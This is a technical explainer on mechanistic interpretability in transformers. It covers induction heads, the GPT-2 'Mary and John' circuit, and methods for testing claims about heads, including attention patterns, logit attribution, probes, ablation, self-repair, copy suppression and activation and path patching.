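# Evidence for circuits and induction heads in transformer models

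## Attention heads, circuits and the claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. It is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In language models, much of the work concerns attention heads, small units that move information from one place in a text to another, and circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. The best-known head is the induction head, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described it in December 2021, and in March 2022 they proposed that induction heads might account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt.

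Statements like these vary a lot in strength. "This head does copying" may mean that someone saw a pattern in the head's attention on a few sentences, or that someone switched off nearly everything else in the model and found the copying intact. Understanding why these claims are so different requires knowing what a head computes.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have used heavily. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The model then applies its layers in order. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron),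 a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every head and every MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in. Only the heads carry information between positions.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the model's probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities, and a difference of 1 makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Experimenters often measure a model's success by the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

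Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds on this fact. A head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote without any component in between passing it on, so it makes sense to speak of a connection between two distant heads.

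For a single head, let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. The head first computes a score for each pair of a current position i and an earlier (or equal) position j:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

Here W_Q produces the "query" of the current position and W_K the "key" of the earlier one. (Working models also divide the score by a constant.) For each i, exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one yields the attention pattern Aᵢⱼ, the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The head's output at position i is then

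h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where W_V extracts a "value" from each earlier position and W_O writes the weighted sum back into the stream.

The four matrices act only in pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V is the OV matrix, which determines what it writes when it attends there. (Researchers also call them the QK and OV circuits, a narrower use of "circuit" than the one below.) Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment that runs the model once, records all the attention patterns, and then runs the model again with those patterns frozen. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, provided the model has only attention layers and layer normalisation (a rescaling step) is set aside.

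A picture of a head's attention therefore shows A but not the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend to a default token when they find no match. The value vector at that token is small, so the head moves almost no information despite attending strongly. In any layer after the first, the xᵢ and xⱼ in the formula already contain the outputs of earlier heads, so an earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values. When it changes the keys, the effect is called K-composition, which induction depends on.

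This algebra does not work for MLPs, because they apply a nonlinear function to their input. MLPs also make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account that covers only attention heads leaves out most of the model.

### What a circuit is

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the forward pass, such as heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. It defines a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring the subgraph to be "sufficient to produce a target behavior". Both definitions identify components and the connections between them. To explain the behavior, a circuit claim must also describe what the components compute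 and which inputs that description covers.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that supplies the missing last word of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The researchers looked for heads that act directly on the logits, and five stood out: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head).

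This list of five important heads explains very little. Two of them, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right answer less likely, which a ranking by size of effect would hide. The other three attend to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, but the list doesn't show why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". It would fit equally well with a model that favoured whichever name came first. The three heads attend to "Mary" because a group of earlier heads writes into their queries and turns their attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues describe the computation as finding all the names, discarding any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and it covers sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

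A circuit found on one set of prompts can explain much less of a model's behavior on similar prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave models prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask for the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, they found a circuit using prompts that ask about the first object. It recovered 0.93 of the model's logit difference on those prompts, measured from a baseline with every component ablated, but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth object. Most people would call this one task and would expect a circuit "for" it to cover both kinds of prompt.

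The graph is partly the researcher's choice. Its nodes can be whole heads, the separate queries, keys and values of each head, or single neurons. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that the choice of edges determines which effects count as direct and which as mediated. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their graph and did not intervene on them in the main experiments. In a side experiment, knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. The 26-head circuit therefore depends on MLPs that the graph leaves out.

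*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps, which are decomposing the network, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions. Listing attention heads contributes only to the first step, and it may be a poor way to start, since the paper cites evidence that single heads, like single neurons, often do several unrelated things.

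### Induction and its two definitions

The text "The cat sat. The cat" has six tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token. A model that has detected the pattern should predict "sat" next. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and writes a record of that token into the current position. Position 3 then holds "sat" together with a record that "cat" came before. The later head is the induction head. At position 6, its query comes from the current token, "cat". It compares this query with the keys of all earlier positions, which carry the previous-token head's records. Position 3 matches because its predecessor is "cat". The induction head attends there, and its OV matrix copies "sat", raising that token's logit.

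In symbols, let eⱼ be the embedding of the token at position j. After an ideal previous-token head with OV matrix P has run, the stream at position j is eⱼ + P eⱼ₋₁. Keeping only the plain embedding eᵢ on the query side, the induction head's score becomes

sᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ + eᵢᵀ W_QK P eⱼ₋₁

with W_QK for its QK matrix. The second term is the K-composition. If the matrix W_QK P gives high values when the tokens on its two sides are the same, the head attends to whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token. Without an earlier head the second term is missing, and the score depends only on the tokens at i and j themselves. This is why a standard transformer with one layer cannot form induction heads.

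Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement by studying the weights of a small two-layer model without MLPs, and their paper effectively defines an induction head as a head that works this way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, conceded that the earlier paper had been vague about the definition and had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They wanted to look for induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters, where they could not read the mechanism from the weights, so they defined the heads by behaviour instead. When a sequence of random tokens is repeated, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In ordinary text, a head might attend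 to "sat" merely because "sat" often follows "cat", so the test uses random tokens, where such associations don't help.

Anyone who can run a model can apply the behavioural definition. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, reported using it to find candidate induction heads in two publicly available models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo. But the behavioural definition doesn't specify how a head produces its behaviour, and a head can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other.

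Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism for the same behaviour, which uses the position code that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream for each token. In the example, an earlier head at position 6 attends to the first "cat" and copies its position code, 2. The later head shifts that code forward by one and attends to position 3. This later head behaves as an induction head, but its weights do not match the one Elhage and colleagues described, since no previous-token head takes part and the earlier head alters the later head's queries instead of its keys.

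The behavioural definition also has no sharp boundary, because prefix matching and copying both come in degrees. In their 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends from a word to the matching place in a translation of the same sentence. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. They still counted it as an induction head, and guessed that later layers complete its computation. In small attention-only models, the behavioural scores track measures taken from the weights, so the choice of definition matters less. In larger models, calling a head an induction head usually describes its behaviour on random tokens and does not imply the two-head mechanism.

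### Five claims about a head

The same care applies to any claim that links a head to something the model does. It helps to distinguish five such claims, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The head correlates with the behaviour. | On fresh inputs, the head's activity no longer varies with the behaviour. |
| The head affects the behaviour. | Changing the head's output leaves the behaviour as it was, or shifts it no more than the same change to an arbitrary head does. |
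| The head performs a stated step. | When an experimenter alters the input to that step, the head's attention or output does not change as the description predicts. |
| The head belongs to a circuit that accounts for the behaviour. | The circuit fails to reproduce the behaviour once everything outside it is ablated, or does equally well without the head. |
| That circuit is the only such account. | A different circuit, or a different description of the same one, passes the same tests. |

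Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. For example, the attention pattern of a previous-token head shows that it attends to the previous token, but not that its main use is to influence where another head attends.

The claims are ordered by strength, but a claim does not necessarily imply the one above it. A head that adds the same vector on every input correlates with nothing, yet deleting it can spoil the output if later components rely on that vector. Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of reliance when setting heads to zero gave noisy results, so they substituted average outputs instead. Removing a head can also cause only a small drop even if the head does the stated step whenever it is present. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that are normally idle in this role did part of the copying.

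A description of the step a head performs needs to name the inputs it applies to, just as a description of a circuit does. The circuit for "Mary and John" contains induction heads, which at the second "John" attend to the token after the first "John", as the definition says. The rest of the circuit uses their signal that "John" is a repeat and their pointer to where it first occurred. It does not use the continuation that an induction head would ordinarily promote. Calling them induction heads is correct, but the name would mislead anyone who inferred their job in this sentence from it.

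Uniqueness is the hardest of the five to establish, and some philosophers doubt that it is the right requirement. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as carving a network "at its joints". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that this assumes a single natural way to divide it. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real mechanism, and Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. This seems right for levels of description, since an account in terms of heads and one in terms of neurons can both be true. But uniqueness is still a problem within a single level, because two proposed circuits made of heads may pass the same tests, for the same behaviour on the same inputs, and yet contain different heads.

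## What reading and removing a single head can show

Researchers who study a single head mostly use four procedures. Three of them measure the head's attention pattern, its direct contribution to the logits, and the information that a simple classifier can recover from its output, all during an ordinary run of the model. The fourth, ablation, replaces the head's output and measures how the prediction changes. The first three take little compute and do not change the model's computation, but they do not show what the model would do without the head. Ablation does, but its result is hard to interpret because later layers respond to the change.

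### Attention patterns

A researcher obtains an attention pattern by running the model on a prompt and recording one head's weights Aᵢⱼ. Many of these patterns look meaningful. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews early work of this kind, including a 2019 finding by Clark and colleagues that some heads link a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake".

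A head's attention pattern does not show what the head takes from the positions it attends to, because that depends on the OV matrix. In "The cat sat. The cat", a head attending to position 3 might copy only the information about "cat" stored there, and not "sat" itself. Its OV matrix might write the copied material in a direction that no later component uses. Or the head might lower the logit of the token it attends to, though most people would guess from the pattern that it raises it.

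Experiments confirm that attention patterns can be a poor guide to importance. Kadem and Zheng report that Jain and Wallace (2019) found very different attention patterns that gave identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing some tokens with low attention caused severe failures. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives a clear example from two heads in the first layer of a transformer for tabular data. Their attention was equally concentrated on a multiplication task, with a normalised entropy of 0.22 for both (lower means more concentrated), but only one had a large effect when ablated.

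Attention patterns are more useful for describing a head that an experiment has already picked out. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used them this way in three models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters. In each model, the experimenters replaced each head's output in turn with its average and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the right name over a repeated one. They then measured the chosen heads' attention from the final position to the second occurrence of the repeated name, and found shares of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527. A search for such heads with a cut-off of 0.5 would have missed the one in the middle-sized model.

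### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how far a component's own output pushes the prediction towards one token and away from another. It works because the residual stream is a sum. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, takes the vector o that the head writes at the last position, and computes

direct contribution = (u_right − u_wrong) · o / σ

Here u_right and u_wrong are the unembedding vectors of the right and wrong answers, and σ is the scale by which the final layer normalisation divides the stream on that run. Repeating this calculation for every component, including the embedding, gives a list of contributions that add up to the logit difference, apart from constant bias terms. A value of 0.5 means the head's output, taken alone, puts the right answer 0.5 logits further ahead.

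The method misses a head's effects through other components. In the induction example, the previous-token head writes at position 3 but the model makes its prediction at position 6, so the head's direct contribution is zero, even though the induction head could not find "sat" without the previous-token head. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. Ablating its early attention layers changed the prediction a lot, yet those layers contributed almost nothing directly.

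A direct contribution can also overstate a head's effect, because later layers may cancel part of what the head wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's addition pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's addition pointed more strongly against it, so the next layer does respond to the one before it.

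They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Circuit researchers have relied heavily on GPT-2, so direct contributions may have looked more dependable than they are in newer models. The risk of misreading a head's direct contribution is smaller near the output, because the cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a particular fact can be read from a head's output. The researcher collects the head's output o for each labelled prompt, such as a prompt labelled "addition" or "subtraction", and fits the probe by finding a vector w and a number b such that w · o + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts that were not used to fit it.

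High probe accuracy shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. The researcher chose w to fit the label, while later components read directions set by their own weights, which may not include w. Suppose a head copies the embedding of "Mary" to the last position. If that embedding also encodes capitalization, a probe for capitalization will succeed even if no later component uses it to predict the name.

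Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, probed heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each kind of task, such as arithmetic or dates, he used ablation to choose five heads that mattered. Probes on the heads' outputs distinguished the kinds of task with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93. But when he varied the surface form of the prompts separately from the computation, the strongest directions in the outputs sometimes followed the surface form.

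Quirke also found a direction in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that clearly separated addition from subtraction inside a longer calculation. Adding this direction while the model generated its answer did not make it switch operations. He had checked that the added vector was large enough to disturb the output, so its size does not explain the failure. The model might still use the same information in another form or at another layer.

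### Ablation by zero, mean and resampling

To ablate a head, a researcher runs the model on a set of prompts, replaces the head's output with a substitute vector, and lets all later layers compute from the altered residual stream. The resulting change in a chosen measure of success is the head's total effect, which includes its effects through other components.

A drop in performance on one task needs to be compared with results on other tasks, since damaging an important component may harm all of them. When Quirke set five selected heads in the Qwen model to zero, the log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875 nats on time arithmetic and by at most 0.486 on the other kinds of task. This is good evidence that the five heads matter more for time arithmetic than for the other tasks, but it does not show which step they perform.

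The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, which also deletes any constant output that later layers rely on. For example, a head's output in some direction might always lie between 4 and 6 on ordinary text, with only the deviation from 5 carrying information. Setting the output to zero removes the 5 along with the information and gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Those layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the information the head carried.

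Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, which keeps the 5 in this example. The average can still be unrealistic. If a head writes "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, the average is a blend the head never produces. Resampling avoids this by inserting the head's actual output from another prompt, chosen at random. That output may carry misleading information into the current prompt. Results also vary with the prompt chosen, so researchers average them over many prompts.

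Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one side effect of all three substitutes. The final layer normalisation divides the stream by a scale that grows with the stream's length, so an ablation that shortens the stream enlarges everything left in it. They tested head 11.2 of the open model Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The scale shrank on 90.66% of those tokens with resampling, on 98.75% with the mean and on all of them with zeros. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had supported that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

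Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three substitutes on a common scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differ in a single detail. Let a be a neuron's activation on the true statement, a′ its activation on the false one and m the midpoint. Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the false statement's value. Suppose the activation is a = 3 for the true statement and a′ = 1 for the false one. Zero ablation then gives a dose of λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which inserts an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of removing the signal. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but can be far from neutral for individual pairs. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset mean is 2.2,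 the dose is 2, which strengthens the signal for "true".

### Self-repair

Even with a well-chosen substitute, ablation tends to understate what a head does because later components partly compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the invented example below, head A copies the right answer, head B lowers the logit of whatever A has copied, and head C also copies the answer but does little when A has already copied it. The numbers are direct contributions to the logit difference, ignoring normalisation.

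| Component | Normal run | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Head C | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Everything else | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Ablating head A lowers the output by only 0.7 logits, although the head's direct contribution was 2.0. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct contribution, which here is −0.7 − (−2.0) = 1.3. Head B adds 0.5 of this by suppressing less, and head C adds 0.8 by copying more. The odds in favour of the right answer fall from about 20 to 1 to about 10 to 1, but would have fallen below 3 to 1 without self-repair.

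McGrath and colleagues documented the effect in Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct contribution before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and after an ablation they lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout.

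Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on general text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens, and in several other models. On average the repair was incomplete, and for the same head it could restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another. The change in the normalisation scale alone offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they call this figure directional because it depends on how they handled extreme values. A few MLP neurons that behave like head B accounted for much of the remaining repair.

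They consider this tolerable for deciding which heads belong to a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the others and still stand out, but researchers may wrongly drop a borderline head. Rushing and Nanda also noticed, without testing it systematically, that previous-token and induction heads seemed to show no self-repair.

The word "repair" suggests a mechanism that waits for damage, which Ahmad and colleagues dispute. In four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false, they set one or two key neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later units then contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the units, the contribution E followed roughly a straight line,

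E(λ) = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for that unit. A unit that came into action only after damage would stay flat and then rise. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the unit contributed more to the right verdict as the key neurons' signal weakened. On this view, head C in the example responds to head A all the time, and ablating A only makes the response visible. The evidence is good for the units they tested, but they had picked those units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The straight line also held only for activations in the range that ordinary prompts produce. In the GPT-2 small circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line.

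Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with the one it takes on the opposite statement does not necessarily do so.

Self-repair also varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave six Pythia models the "Mary and John" task and zeroed heads that retrieve the right name. They compared the models at the point where the lost direct contribution came to 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so zeroing the heads slightly improved the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the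 output. Ablation results therefore can't be corrected by a fixed factor.

A better check is to ablate the head again while holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. When Gupta and colleagues did this in the largest model, at a somewhat higher level of damage, the harm grew by about 0.30 logits. Backup responses were therefore still reducing the harm, even though the other heads' direct contributions had risen by only 0.07 logits in total.

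### Negative heads and copy suppression

Some heads lower the right answer's logit, so removing them improves the answer. Researchers call these negative heads, and the standard examples are heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the "Mary and John" circuit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and found that it is useful there, although both heads look like defects on the "Mary and John" task alone.

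"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" claims that the main role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. The same behavior explains why the head does harm in the task where earlier heads correctly predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence. Across ordinary text the head reduces the model's prediction error, so the label "negative" describes only its effect on that task.

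The researchers first checked the two parts of the claim in the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed how the logits would change if the head attended to that token alone. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then computed which token the head would attend to most if the stream at the current position predicted a single token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching identical tokens. But the match was weaker when they replaced the prediction with the token's own embedding (after the first MLP), which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

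These calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also built an ablation for real text that keeps only the claimed function. At each position, the head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the earlier tokens. For the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, they kept only the part of each vector that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They replaced the other vectors with mean values. If the claim is right, this reduced head should have nearly the same effect as the original.

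They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The share of the head's effect explained is

1 − D_kept / D_mean

where D_kept is the average divergence from the normal output under the special ablation and D_mean is the divergence when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its mean. If full removal moved the output by 0.100 and the special ablation moved it by 0.023, the share would be 77%. The measured share was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it reads from gave 95.2%. On the 1% of completions where removing the head mattered most, the share was 88.1%.

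This claim has more support than most claims about a single head. It specifies the inputs, the step and the effect, and it was tested on general text instead of one template. The 76.9% figure is still limited because the special ablation keeps the head's actual attention weights for the tokens it retains. The test therefore doesn't require the description to predict how strongly the head will act in a given context, which the authors say they cannot explain. The explained share was lower when they also restricted the head's queries to the directions of predicted tokens, so something else in the residual stream influences where the head attends.

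Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, as with head B in the invented example. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the right name, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which work differently.

Later work has found similar heads elsewhere, but their importance varies. Gupta and colleagues measured about 1.1 logits of copy suppression in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, or 25% of its normal logit difference, and only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12-billion-parameter one. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head lowers the logits of tokens that another head copies, and both attend to the same positions. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot receive the other's output.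 Its attention and its effect on the logits look much like those of head 10.7 in GPT-2, but it cannot be responding to an earlier prediction as that head does.

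## What moving activations between prompts can show

Ablation can't show what a suppressing head responds to, because it removes everything the head contributes. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ only in the information under study, then copies an activation from the run on one prompt into the run on the other.

### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in" (correct answer "Paris"), and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in" (correct answer "Rome").

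1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a head's output, with the value saved from the clean run. All later layers compute from the replacement.

Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

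effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 4/8 = 0.5. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean preference, and 0 means it leaves LD unchanged. A negative effect means the patch pushes the model further towards "Rome". Researchers normally repeat the patched run for many components, positions and prompt pairs.

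The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives three comparisons for "The Colosseum is in". Patching with an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language. Patching with "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates where it chooses which fact to recall. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, even if the model needs them. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that establish that the answer is a country.

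### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, restores a clean activation in a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. Researchers can also use noising, which inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run, to test whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer.

Moving activations in the two directions can give different results. Suppose heads A and B both write to a later component C, which produces the answer. C may need correct input from both heads (an AND arrangement) or from at least one (an OR arrangement).

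| Arrangement | Restore A's clean output in a corrupted run | Insert A's corrupted output into a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No change, because B is still corrupted | The answer is lost |
| OR | The answer returns | No change, because B is still clean |

The same holds for B. A search that only restores activations will therefore miss both heads in the AND arrangement, and one that only breaks them will miss both in the OR arrangement. Both arrangements are realistic, since heads that depend on one another can behave like an AND, and a head with a backup behaves like an OR. The OR case explains why ablation misses heads when there is self-repair.

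*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after a restoring patch as a sign that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. That inference is wrong in the AND arrangement, where restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged even though A carries half of the information C needs.

Positive results need care too, because a restored activation already reflects what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to recover "Prize", because that output was computed in the clean run from the word the head copied. Restoring the head alone does nothing if the second word is still wrong. In the extreme case,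 restoring the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always recovers the answer, so doing so shows nothing about how the model computed it.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. Path patching restricts the change to one connection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, credits this extension to Wang and colleagues and to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

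To test the connection from head A to a later component C, the experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves A's output on each. Call these outputs a and a*. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can give C the input

x_C − a + a*

while every component between A and C keeps its original output. C then computes from this altered input, and the model continues from there. If the answer changes, A affects it through its direct connection to C.

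Path patching can distinguish two cases that ordinary patching cannot. In the first, component A influences component C only through a third component, B. In the second, A influences C directly, while B also receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A's whole output changes the model's answer in both cases, but patching only the connection from A to C has an effect only in the second.

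In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring two connections is enough to bring back "Prize": the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. Corrupting connections reveals a third, from the head to the neuron. The model still answers "Prize" when every connection except these three is corrupted. The tests differ because restoring a cross-section of the circuit is enough to recover the answer, but the answer survives corruption only if the whole circuit stays intact.

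Path patching every connection would take many tests. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, even before separating queries, keys and values. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest patching large pieces of the model first and using path patching on the few components that stand out. Patching heads one at a time can miss parts of a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda did this after changing the repeated name in the "Mary and John" task, they detected only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

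### How the set-up changes the result

Patching results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues (2022) located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers by adding strong random noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts, corrupting the prompt either with noise or by swapping in another subject, such as "Colosseum". Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

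One likely reason is that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. In the "Mary and John" task, the three name-copying heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the earlier heads that influence where these heads attend, the normalised effect was 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. They call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. They still recommend replacement wherever suitable words exist. This seems right, because the corrupted run is then a normal run on another prompt.

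The results depend just as much on which word is changed. The search that found one of the three name-copying heads had changed only the second "John". When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. A head that doesn't show up in one patching experiment may handle information that is the same in both prompts.

The choice of metric can hide components. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the correct name, they missed negative head 11.10. The corrupted prompt had already lowered that probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 cut-off. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both negative heads with it.

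The logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model indiscriminately. The model strongly prefers "Rome" on the corrupted prompt, so such a patch will lower the logit of "Rome" and look like a partial recovery of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately and computing several metrics, since each takes little extra computation once the runs are done.

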